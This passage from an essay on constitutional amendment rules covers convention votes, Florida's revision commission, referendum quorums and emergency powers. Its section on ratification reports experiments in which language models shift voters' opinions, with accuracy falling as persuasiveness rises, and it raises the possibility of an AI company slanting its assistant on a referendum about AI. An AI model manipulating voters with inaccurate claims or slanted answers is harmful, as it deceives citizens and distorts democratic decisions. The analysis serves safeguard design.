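| Alaska | 10 years | 28% (2002), 33% (2012), 30% (2022) |
| Hawaii | 10 years | 37% (1998), 35% (2008), 26% (2018) |
| New Hampshire | 10 years | 49% (2002), 36% (2012), 34% (2022) |
| Michigan | 16 years | 28% (1994), 33% (2010), about 25% (2026, early count) |
| Missouri | 20 years | 30% (1982), 35% (2002), 32% (2022) |
| New York | 20 years | 40% (1977), 37% (1997), 17% (2017) |
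| Ohio | 20 years | 38% (1972), 39% (1992), 32% (2012) |

Michigan voters rejected a constitutional convention on 3 November 2026, and will be asked again in 2042. The Associated Press called the result that evening, with 15 per cent of the votes counted and 75.5 per cent of those against, as Dailey (2026) reported in *'Money Out of Politics' ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails*. The state certified the election on 23 November, according to *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election* (Michigan Secretary of State, 2026). Labour, business and advocacy groups had spent nearly $3 million against the proposal, according to House (2026) in *Michigan elections*.

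### How legislatures and counting rules weaken the question

Oklahoma's constitution requires the state to ask voters every 20 years whether to hold a convention, but it has not done so since 1970. The legislature refused to put the question on the ballot in 1990. In 1994 it asked voters to abolish the requirement. They declined, but legislators have continued to ignore it. Iowans voted for a convention in the early 1920s, but their legislature never passed the law needed to hold one, according to concon.info's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information*.

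Counting rules can also turn a majority of yes votes into a defeat:

- **Hawaii, 1996.** The yes side won by 163,869 votes to 160,153. About 45,000 people left the question blank, and the state's Supreme Court ruled that blank ballots counted towards the total, which cut the yes share to 44 per cent. Voters rejected a convention outright two years later.
- **Maryland, 2010.** The yes side won 54 per cent of the votes on the question. But it needed a majority of everyone who voted in the election, and its 897,239 votes were only about 48 per cent of them.

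concon.info accuses both legislatures of exploiting vague wording. Ballotpedia reads Maryland's constitution as plainly requiring a majority of all voters. Either way, people who skipped the question had the same effect as opponents, like the Greek members who voted "present" on the AI clause.

Michigan once had a similar rule, according to Ballotpedia's *Michigan Constitutional Convention Question (1926)*. Citizens removed it by petition in 1960, and the state's voters last approved a convention in 1961.

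A drafter can prevent most of this by counting only yes and no votes and by writing the dates for electing delegates into the constitution. The duty to ask the question should fall on a named official rather than the legislature. Hawaii gives it to the lieutenant governor. Courts should have clear authority to order the vote if that official fails to act.

### Why voters refuse

Dinan distinguishes the motives of legislators, voters and organised groups. Legislators fear that a convention will weaken the legislature, take over its agenda and turn its delegates into rivals. Voters worry about a "Pandora's box" of unexpected changes, and groups want to keep the provisions they have already won. J. H. Snider, who runs concon.info, emphasises obstruction by legislatures more. Obstruction explains what happened in Oklahoma, and the counting rules explain the results in Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland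 in 2010. But in the other 34 votes from 1986 to 2022, more people voted no than yes, so public opinion explains most of the results.

In Michigan, opponents argued that a convention would waste money and let special interests rewrite the constitution. They included groups on opposite sides of the abortion debate, Planned Parenthood of Michigan and Right to Life of Michigan. A convention could have reopened the abortion-rights amendment that voters approved in 2022. Right to Life presumably wants that amendment repealed, so its opposition suggests that fear of what else delegates might do can outweigh hope for a particular change. The final vote on ratification evidently didn't reassure either group. Their concern has some basis, because delegates can combine a popular proposal with an unpopular one.

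Another explanation is that people have easier ways to get what they want. Michigan voters passed a citizens' initiative banning campaign spending by utilities and large state contractors on the same day they rejected a convention. If this explanation is right, support for conventions should be lower where citizens can propose constitutional amendments by petition, but the difference is small. Across the votes from 1986 to 2022, the average yes share was 32 per cent in Michigan, Missouri, Montana and Ohio, which allow such petitions, and 37 per cent in the eight states that don't. (Illinois is in neither group because it allows them only for its article on the legislature.) Most voters rejected a convention even where the legislature controls every other route to amendment, so fear of an open-ended revision is the better explanation.

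### Florida's commission

Florida's Constitution Revision Commission meets every 20 years without a vote to convene it. Its 37 members hold hearings and send proposals directly to the ballot. The governor appoints 15 members, the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint nine each, the chief justice appoints three, and the attorney general fills the remaining seat. Voters must approve each proposal, and since 2006 approval has required 60 per cent of the vote.

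The commission has met three times. Voters rejected all eight of its proposals in 1978 but approved eight of nine in 1998. In 2018 they approved all seven that reached the ballot, after the state's Supreme Court had removed an eighth. Even the first commission had some influence. After voters rejected its proposed right to be free from government intrusion into private life, the legislature put a similar right on the ballot, and voters adopted it in 1980.

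A commission therefore produces changes far more reliably than a convention question does, but one party can control most of its appointments. When a party holds the governorship and both chambers, as in 2017, its leaders choose 33 of the 37 members. The 2018 commission also grouped unrelated subjects, so voters had to accept or reject a ban on offshore oil drilling together with a ban on vaping in indoor workplaces. In 2022 about 54 per cent of voters chose to abolish the commission, but it survived because abolition needed 60 per cent.

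A drafter of AI protections could keep the automatic meeting but change who sits on the commission. The opposition could appoint as many members as the government, and a lottery could select the rest from ordinary citizens. Requiring each proposal to cover only one subject would stop the commission from attaching a weaker surveillance limit to a popular change.

### Whether a shorter cycle would help

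If a problem appears at a random time, the next vote is, on average, half the interval away, which is five years under a ten-year cycle and ten under a 20-year one. The convention then takes more time. Michigan approved its last one in 1961 and adopted the resulting constitution in 1963. This process is too slow to fix an AI clause that goes out of date within two or three years.

Under the earlier formula for review intervals, if a 20-year cycle is best for clauses that go out of date every 20 years, a cycle of about six years is best for clauses that go out of date every two. But the formula assumes that every review makes the needed repairs, and convention votes no longer do. If every vote has the same chance of producing a convention, a chance above 8 per cent is implausible after 38 failures in a row. Even at 8 per cent, asking every ten years would produce a convention only about once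 in 125 years, and asking every four years about once in 50.

Asking the question more often also costs more. Opponents of a convention in Michigan would have had to run four campaigns in 16 years instead of one, and groups that defend existing rights would have to win every time. Voters might take less notice of a question they kept seeing, which would help the better-organised side.

New Hampshire's experience is more encouraging. It held more than ten conventions between 1850 and 1984, mostly while it was asking voters every seven years whether to hold one. These conventions mainly proposed separate amendments, each of which needed two thirds of the vote to pass. People may accept conventions more readily when a single convention can do less damage, though New Hampshire voters have become unwilling to call them too.

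A narrower question might reduce the fear of unexpected changes. Michigan's ballot asked about a "general revision", so voters could not choose to reconsider just one chapter. In Kansas, the legislature can call a convention limited to a particular article. A constitution could require a vote every six years on whether to hold a convention limited to its chapter on AI. Some delegates would certainly try to go further, so courts would have to annul any proposals outside that chapter. The Philadelphia convention of 1787, for example, met to revise the Articles of Confederation but wrote a new constitution instead.

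The convention question is a poor tool for routine corrections, such as changes to lists and thresholds, which statutes and mandatory reviews can handle much faster. It is better suited to problems that legislators do not want to fix, such as an AI inspectorate that the governing parties have deliberately left weak.

### AI tools for drafting and deliberation

AI could make a convention quicker and let far more people take part. Albert and Frazier, drawing on their work as constitutional advisers, argue that AI can now write a constitution for any country, but they don't recommend leaving the whole job to it. The many steps in making a constitution need different amounts of popular participation, and they think AI could assist with some steps and carry out others alone.

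A convention could use AI systems to help with drafting, for example by testing a proposed surveillance clause against hundreds of imagined technologies, as the earlier comparison tested three drafts against two. The systems could also look for conflicts with other articles and explain each proposal to voters in ordinary language. Rhode Island requires a bipartisan commission to gather information on constitutional issues before each convention vote, and a commission like that could do this work in advance.

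The best-known experiment on AI-assisted deliberation is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support. The members criticised the draft, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. This is good evidence that AI can help people find wording they can share, but the participants were not bargaining over who would hold power, and no organised interest was trying to influence the result.

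Faster drafting would not remove the political obstacles. In 2011 a council of 25 Icelanders drafted a constitution in about four months, publishing drafts online and receiving thousands of comments. In an advisory referendum in 2012, two thirds of voters supported using it as the basis for a new constitution, but parliament never adopted it. Even with better software to sort the comments, the council would still have needed parliament's approval.

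AI assistance also creates a conflict of interest when the subject is AI. Delegates writing limits on AI companies might rely on a system built by one of those companies, and a slight bias in its drafts could be very hard to notice. A convention can reduce this risk by using systems from several competing developers and publishing the instructions and drafts. It should also give delegates on every side equally good tools, since a faction with a much better system could write most of the amendments before its opponents had read them.

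## Ratifying amendments by referendum when AI can persuade voters

Many constitutions leave the final decision on an amendment to voters after parliament or a convention has drafted it. Australia, Denmark, Ireland, Japan and Switzerland require a referendum on every amendment. Other countries hold one only for changes to their most protected provisions, or when an amendment passes parliament by a narrow margin.

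If a constitution gets its authority from the people, as Roznai holds, there is a good case for asking them before changing it. A referendum also restrains politicians. A party with two thirds of parliament could vote to extend its own term, but it would still have to convince voters, who gain nothing from it. This protection depends on voters reaching their own judgement, so it weakens if someone with a much better AI system can change enough minds cheaply.

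### How referendum rules differ

| Rule | Country | What an amendment needs | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Ireland | More yes votes than no votes | About seven in ten proposals passed up to 2024 |
| Turnout quorum | Moldova | A majority, with at least a third of registered voters taking part | Failed on turnout in 2010, passed narrowly in 2024 |
| Approval quorum | Denmark | A majority, with yes votes from at least 40 per cent of the electorate | Failed in 1939 with 92 per cent of the vote, when the quorum was 45 per cent |
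| Double majority | Australia | A national majority, and majorities in at least four of the six states | 8 of 45 proposals passed |

A turnout quorum stops a small, motivated group from changing the constitution while everyone else stays at home. But it can cause no votes to help an amendment pass. In 2010, 88 per cent of Moldovans who voted wanted to elect their president directly, but the referendum failed because only 30.3 per cent of registered voters took part. If another 82,000 or so opponents had voted no, the amendment would have passed with 80 per cent. Under Denmark's rule, a no vote never helps an amendment, because only yes votes count towards the quorum.

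*The results of the confirmatory Constitutional Referendum on Justice*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, explains that Italy has a 50 per cent turnout quorum for referendums on repealing ordinary laws but none for those on constitutional amendments. In June 2022, 74 per cent of voters supported separating the careers of judges and prosecutors, but the vote had no effect because only about 21 per cent of the electorate took part. When a constitutional amendment on the same subject went to a referendum in March 2026, turnout was 56 per cent and 47 per cent of voters supported it. Many opponents probably stayed at home in 2022 because low turnout was the easier way to defeat the proposal.

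Australia's rule is among the hardest to satisfy. An absolute majority of each house of parliament must normally pass the amendment first, and voters decide two to six months later, according to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Constitutional referendums*. In addition to the state majorities, the amendment needs a national majority, which includes voters in the two mainland territories, according to the Commission's *Referendums 101*. Australia needs no quorum because voting is compulsory.

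The constitutional lawyer Kildea (2025) counts 45 proposals that Australian federal governments have put to referendum, of which 8, or 18 per cent, passed. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Referendum Background* lists only five that won the national vote but failed to win enough states. In 1977, for example, a proposal to hold elections for both houses on the same day won 62 per cent of the national vote but only three states. Without the state requirement, 13 of the 45 would have passed, still less than a third.

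Other records suggest that the rule matters less than agreement between the parties. Swiss amendments also need a double majority, of voters and cantons, yet about three quarters of those parliament proposes pass. Kildea points out that Australian state governments have won nine of their twelve constitutional referendums. In 2022, polls showed about 60 per cent of Australians in favour of the Voice, a proposed Indigenous advisory body. The main opposition party then campaigned against it, and only 40 per cent voted yes in 2023. Opinion on a constitutional question can therefore shift by about 20 points in a year of ordinary campaigning.

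### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. In these, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinion by about nine points, while reading a 200-word message from the same model moved it by six. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the conversation's effect remained.

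*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) tested AI persuasion during real election campaigns. In the United States, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points, and about a third of that effect lasted a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025). David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the effect was not huge but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. In Canada and Poland, support differed by about ten points between people who talked to an AI arguing for one candidate and those who talked to an AI arguing for the rival.

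The same study included a ballot measure, which is closer to a constitutional referendum. In 2024 Massachusetts voted on whether to legalise some psychedelic drugs, and the researchers tested about 500 people:

- Strong opponents who talked to an AI arguing for a yes vote ended up 15 points more favourable than strong opponents who had a control conversation.
- Strong supporters who talked to an AI arguing for a no vote ended up 6 points less favourable than their control group.
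- Among the 193 people with less extreme views, those whom the AI urged to vote yes finished 23 points above those whom it urged to vote no. The effect in each direction was presumably about half of that.

These groups were small, and the true gap in the last one could plausibly be from 17 to 28 points. But it makes sense that the effects were larger than in the presidential race, because most Americans already had firm views about Trump and few had thought much about psychedelics. A referendum on how to appoint AI inspectors would be more like the psychedelics vote.

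AI conversations can also be more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. One question was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. A conversation with a model raised the share in favour by 20 points, and a campaign video raised it by 14. An earlier study with an older model found no clear difference. The comparison slightly favours the AI, because the video lasted at most a minute and the conversation held people's attention for longer.

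*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

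*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI could get people to sign petitions and donate money, but that its effects on their attitudes could be unrelated to its effects on their actions. None of these experiments observed how people voted.

### What makes a model persuasive, and what happens to accuracy

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive:

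| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The second method raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, which could run on a laptop, from about six points to nine, matching one version of GPT-4o. A group that no AI company would serve could therefore build its own persuasive system.

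The more persuasive models made more factual claims. When Lin and colleagues told their models to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two candidates' AIs shrank from 10 points to 4 in Canada and from 10 to 2 in Poland. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Chen and colleagues found that an instruction to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13.

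Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Across the 2025 experiments, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive methods would move opinion by 16 points, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

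The false claims may be a by-product, since telling one model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. But they could still leave a referendum voter with a false belief about what an amendment would do. In the 2026 experiments, people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Conversations are also private, so the other side may never learn that there is a false claim to correct.

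### From a shift in opinion to a change in the vote

Suppose that one side uses AI to persuade voters and the other does not. The change in its share of the vote is roughly:

Change in vote share = r × s × d × v

Here r is the share of voters who have a conversation, s is the immediate shift in attitude, in points, d is the fraction of that shift that remains on polling day, and v is the change in votes, in percentage points, for each point of attitude change. Setting v to 1 is reasonable given the Canadian evidence, in which a ten-point gap in candidate preference came with gaps of 8 and 10 points in intended votes for the two main candidates.

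In October 2024 Moldovans voted on whether to write the goal of joining the European Union into their constitution, which would make it harder for a later government to change course. Yes won with 50.35 per cent of the vote, by 749,719 votes to 739,155. If 5,282 yes voters had voted no, the result would have been a tie.

Suppose opponents had reached one voter in ten a month before the vote, cutting support among those voters by 9 points at first, and 40 per cent of that effect had lasted until polling day. The yes share would have fallen by 0.1 × 9 × 0.4 = 0.36 points, or about 5,360 votes, just enough to defeat the amendment. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

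| Campaign against the amendment | Voters reached | Effect left on polling day | Votes switched | Result reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the last days | 10% | 12.9 points | 19,200 | Yes |
| A month before | 10% | 3.6 points | 5,360 | Yes, barely |
| Ten months before | 10% | 1.9 points | 2,830 | No |
| A month before, small reach | 1% | 3.6 points | 540 | No |
| A month before, with yes campaigners using equally good AI to reach 8% | 10% | 3.6 points | 1,070 (net) | No |

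The timing and reach of a campaign matter as much as the quality of its AI. In the last few days, opponents would have needed to reach only about 41,000 people. Older methods can also decide a vote this close. Before the referendum, Moldovan police said a Russian-backed network had bribed more than 130,000 voters, nearly as many as the 149,000 the AI campaign would have had to reach.

Most referendums are not so close. In Italy's referendum of March 2026, the no side won by 6.5 points. By the same calculation, a yes campaign working a month before the vote would have had to reach 90 per cent of voters to reverse the result.

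### Reasons to expect smaller effects

The calculation's weakest assumption may be that people will talk to the system. Participants in the experiments were paid, and conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes. Few voters would talk to a campaign's chatbot for that long. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside an experiment, people can often choose whether to engage with persuasive AI, and that voters also hear many competing messages. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

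Both sides can use AI. If they reach equally many voters with equally good systems, their efforts should largely cancel out, as the last row of the table suggests. Persuasion would then change the result only where one side had better AI, more money or earlier access to voters.

But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. When a voter asks an assistant what an amendment would do, the conversation starts without any effort from a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this could give power to the companies that supply the systems, even if everyone has equal access, because those companies can decide which positions their models argue for. If 40 per cent of voters consulted the same assistant and a slight slant in its answers moved their vote by one point, the overall result would shift by 0.4 points, enough to reverse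 the Moldovan result. An AI company would have a motive to slant the answers if the amendment restricted AI companies.

### Italy's referendum of March 2026

The Italian amendment would have separated the careers of judges and prosecutors and split the council that governs them. *Il referendum oltre la propaganda* (L'Indipendente, 2026) reported that Parliament passed it by an absolute majority but fell short of two thirds, which allowed opponents to demand a referendum. On 22 and 23 March, 53.2 per cent voted no.

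Analysts have offered conventional explanations for the result. CISE, an electoral research centre quoted in an article published by the Italian foundation Astrid, found that the referendum drew more previous non-voters to the no side. CISE thought that progressive voters had come to see the vote as a matter of political identity. At least one projection also had the no side ahead before the final weeks. Razzante (2026) reported in *Cala l'attenzione sul referendum, italiani più attenti all'Iran* that in early March the polling company Ipsos gave it 52.4 per cent if turnout was about 42 per cent. Actual turnout was much higher, so the projection is only roughly comparable with the result, but the comparison shows no sign of a large late swing.

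These explanations do not involve AI, but an effect of one point would be very hard to detect in such a vote. In June the communications regulator, AGCOM, published *Informazione e referendum* (2026), a report on how Italians informed themselves about the referendum, which also covers new digital tools. Research on people's sources can show who consulted a chatbot, but not how they would have voted otherwise. To learn that, researchers would have to assign some voters to use a chatbot and others not to during a real campaign.

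A well-resourced campaign can still lose a referendum. In November 2025, Ecuador's voters rejected all four of President Daniel Noboa's proposals, including one for an assembly to write a new constitution, even though he had the advantages of office.

### Safeguards

**Requiring two votes, separated by time,** is a good defence against a burst of persuasion or a fabricated scandal in the last days of a campaign, because the effect has time to fade and journalists have time to check the claims. A gap of one month is too short, since more than a third of the effect may remain. The evidence on decay favours something closer to a year. Nevada requires citizens' proposals for constitutional amendments to win at two successive general elections, two years apart. In 2022, 53 per cent of its voters approved a new system of open primaries and ranked-choice voting, but in 2024, 53 per cent rejected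 it.

A second vote gives much less protection against an assistant that people consult every day, because the persuasion continues between votes. A second vote also delays urgent corrections, so a drafter might require one only for amendments that repeal or weaken a protection.

Ireland has asked randomly chosen citizens to study several constitutional questions before a referendum. A convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians recommended allowing same-sex marriage, which voters approved in 2015 with 62 per cent. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended replacing the constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed to remove the ban in 2018. But in 2024 voters rejected two amendments on family and care by large majorities. A citizens' assembly had considered both subjects, though the government had not used its wording.

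A citizens' assembly can find faults in a proposal before the campaign begins, and it gives voters an explanation from people who are not running for office. It does nothing to stop persuasion during the campaign, and its small membership gives anyone who wants to influence the proposal itself only a few people to target. But members meet over several months, hear witnesses from both sides and compare what they have heard, so a false claim is more likely to be exposed there than in a private conversation with a chatbot.

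**Quorums** stop an amendment from passing while most people are not paying attention. They do not stop AI from persuading the people who vote, and a turnout quorum gives opponents a second way to win, by keeping people at home. The American experiment by Lin and colleagues is somewhat reassuring on this last point, because talking to a candidate's AI made that candidate's supporters two to three points more likely to say they would vote but did not make the other candidate's supporters less likely to. Opponents of an amendment could still use AI to organise a boycott among people who already agree with them, so an approval quorum is safer than a turnout quorum.

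**Disclosure rules.** Labels saying that a message comes from AI may achieve little, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that they do not make messages less persuasive. More informative warnings seem to work better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found, in two studies with 3,208 people, that a general warning about AI persuasion made people less susceptible to it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

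A disclosure rule should therefore require a campaign's chatbot to state who pays for it and which side it supports. For general-purpose assistants, the law could require companies to publish any instructions they give their models about the referendum and to let independent testers check the models' answers throughout the campaign. These rules would not stop a foreign group from running its own model under a false name. Warnings about bias can also do harm, because a campaign could discredit an accurate assistant by falsely calling it partisan.

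Voters also need something to compare an AI's answers with. In Australia, members of parliament who support an amendment write a yes case, those who oppose it write a no case, and the electoral commission sends both to every household with a registered voter, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Referendums and plebiscites*. The commission does not check whether the arguments are true, so a drafter who copies this system might add an independent summary of the amendment's legal effects.

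**Ratification by several bodies.** If an amendment needs a parliamentary supermajority as well as a referendum, someone who can sway voters must also win over opposition legislators, who have different interests and more time to study the text. A double majority adds a geographical test. Australia requires a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states, so a campaign that gains votes only in the largest cities could win the national vote and still fail.

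A double majority also makes an amendment easier to block. In Australia, a proposal fails if most voters in each of the three smallest states vote No, and those states have only about a fifth of the country's voters. This helps protect an existing limit on surveillance from repeal, but a company could also use it to block a new limit on AI companies by concentrating its persuasion on those three states. Parliament can often reduce this danger by first passing the new limit as an ordinary law, which would apply even if the referendum failed.

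## Keeping emergency powers from replacing amendment

Referendums and second votes take months, and a government under attack may have only hours. Emergency powers let it act immediately by temporarily setting aside part of the constitution. About nine in ten constitutions provide for them, as Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report in *State of Emergency*, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. In early May 2020, during the pandemic, 99 countries were in a state of emergency at the same time.

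An emergency provision usually sets out who may declare an emergency, on what grounds and with whose consent. It also lists the powers the government gains, such as suspending rights, censoring the press or seizing property. *Permanent Emergency* argues that constitutions cover the start of an emergency in far more detail than its end.

A slow amendment rule makes emergency powers more tempting. If the Greek AI clause took effect in June 2027 and then hindered the defence against an attack, parliament could not amend it before 2032, but the government could write a decree in an afternoon.

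Emergency powers can replace amendment in three ways. A government can suspend a protection, which leaves the text unchanged but without effect. It can also amend the constitution during the emergency, when its critics are least able to resist. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey's government detained thousands of people without trial and dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, 51 per cent of voters approved amendments that gave the president more power. Finally, a government can make temporary measures permanent. France ended a two-year state of emergency in 2017 by writing versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. These powers were due to expire, but parliament made them permanent in 2021.

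### Germany, 1930 to 1933

All three happened in the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933. Article 48 of its constitution let the president take any measures needed to restore public order, including suspending seven basic rights. The Reichstag, the lower house of parliament, could revoke these measures by majority vote, but Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag.

In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget, and President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by emergency decree. When the Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, Hindenburg dissolved it and issued a new version. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107 in the election that followed. After that, many Reichstag members tolerated decrees because they feared another election. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued 66 emergency decrees.

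Hindenburg made Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The Reichstag building burned on 27 February, and the next day an Article 48 decree suspended personal liberty, free expression, the right of assembly and the privacy of letters and telephone calls. Police arrested thousands of Communists. Even so, the Nazis won only 288 of 647 seats in the 5 March election.

On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, with storm troopers in the hall. The Act let the cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. Because it counted as a constitutional amendment, two thirds of members had to attend and two thirds of those present had to vote yes. All 81 Communists were in prison, in hiding or in exile, and 26 Social Democrats were also absent.

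The Catholic Centre Party supplied about 70 of the yes votes. If it had voted no, the Act would still have won the votes of 69 per cent of the members present, but less than 58 per cent of the full membership. The emergency decree therefore made the amendment easier to pass by removing opponents from the count. A threshold based on all members, like the Greek one, prevents this.

The Enabling Act had a four-year limit, but a Reichstag containing only Nazis and non-party deputies who sat as their guests renewed it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943. The Reichstag Fire Decree also stayed in force until 1945.

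### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in a war or comparable emergency. The president must end it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands this. President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose party held only 108 of the 300 seats, had been in a dispute with the Assembly over his budget and its impeachment of officials.

| Time, 3 to 4 December | What happened |
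|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| About 23:00 | The army bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and takes control of the media |
| Around midnight | Police block the gates, helicopters land special forces, and members climb the fences to get in |
| About 01:00 | All 190 members present vote to end martial law |
| 04:30 | The cabinet approves its end |

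The vote needed 151 members to pass, and it got 172 from the opposition and 18 from Yoon's own party. A motion to impeach him failed on 7 December because his party boycotted it, leaving 195 members present when 200 had to vote yes. A second motion passed with 204 votes on 14 December and suspended him from office. The Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025 by eight votes to none, and voters elected Lee Jae-myung president on 3 June. A criminal court later sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection.

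The German and Korean parliaments both had the power to end an emergency, and both voted to use it. The Korean vote worked partly because a Korean president cannot dissolve the Assembly. It also depended on staff barricading the doors, crowds getting in the soldiers' way, and many soldiers and police officers carrying out their orders half-heartedly, as the Constitutional Court acknowledged. An automated force might have carried out the same orders in full. A president whose party held a majority would also have been much harder to stop, since only 18 of the 108 Assembly members from Yoon's party voted against him that night.

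A drafter can copy the features that helped by barring anyone from dissolving parliament during an emergency and letting a majority of all members end the emergency. The constitution should also let members vote from elsewhere if troops surround the building, and it needs a fallback in case an attack takes down the network they would use. Germany's present constitution provides a small joint committee of both chambers to act when parliament cannot meet.

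### What governments do with emergency powers

Bjørnskov and Voigt score emergency provisions on six points. Three measure how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who may do so, who must consent and which events justify it. The other three measure the powers the government gains, including powers to dissolve parliament, suspend rights and restrict property or the media. Their earlier article, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), found that these rules affect how often governments declare emergencies.

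Giving governments more emergency powers does not seem to produce better results. In up to 122 countries hit by natural disasters between 1990 and 2011, more people died where the constitution granted more of these powers, after accounting for the number of people affected. Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use the powers for other purposes. But the pattern was similar whether or not a government had declared an emergency, so some other feature of these countries may explain it.

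Governments also break the rules on emergencies. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful because the government ignored the procedure, exceeded its powers or kept the emergency going too long. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and emergencies over political turmoil were more often unlawful than those over natural disasters. Requiring a second chamber's approval was associated with more unlawful emergencies, perhaps because it adds a step that governments can fail to follow. During the pandemic, however, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found in *Covid and the Constitution* that unlawful emergencies were more likely in democracies than in autocracies.

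In *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), Bjørnskov and Voigt followed 850 emergencies and found that a fair share of countries soon restored their earlier level of rights. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power, and some countries may never have recovered. In *Autocratization by Decree*, Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. The crises themselves probably explain some of that difference, since a democracy in serious trouble is more likely both to declare an emergency and to decline.

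The pandemic also provides evidence that checks on emergency powers can hold. *The Bound Executive* found that courts insisted on proper procedure and reviewed restrictions on rights, while legislatures and regional governments also pushed back. Checks were weaker in Hungary, where parliament passed a law on 30 March 2020 letting Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree indefinitely, as V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes. Parliament repealed that law in June, but a new emergency began in November, and the governing party amended the constitution during it.

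### Ackerman's rising majority

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed making each renewal of a state of emergency harder to obtain than the last. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he argued that terrorism rarely threatens a state's survival but causes panic, and that politicians respond with permanent restrictions. A short emergency would let the government reassure people and try to prevent a second attack without lasting damage to their rights.

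The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. The legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months by simple majority. The next two-month renewal would require a 60 per cent majority, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent.

Suppose an attack occurs on 1 March 2027 in a country whose parliament has 300 members, 165 of them from the governing party. If the percentages apply to all members and the first renewal lasts two months, the schedule is:

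| Date | Votes needed | Opposition votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | None, for one week | 0 |
| 8 March | 151 | 0 |
| 8 May | 180 (60%) | 15 |
| 8 July | 210 (70%) | 45 |
| 8 September, then every two months | 240 (80%) | 75 |

If only 230 members vote to renew in September, the emergency ends. The government cannot declare a new one the next day with 151 votes, because Ackerman's threshold falls as slowly as it rose. A new emergency would need 240 votes until 8 November, then 210, then 180, and a simple majority only from 8 March 2028.

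The opposition can judge a renewal only if it knows what the government has been doing. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents. He would also have the government compensate innocent people it had detained.

South Africa's constitution lets a simple majority approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it once for up to three months, but later extensions need a 60 per cent majority. Ackerman admired this but thought it too weak, since the African National Congress held 266 of the 400 seats in 1999 and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely. He also criticised Poland's limit of 90 days plus a single 60-day extension, because the emergency must end even if the danger continues, which invites the government to break the law.

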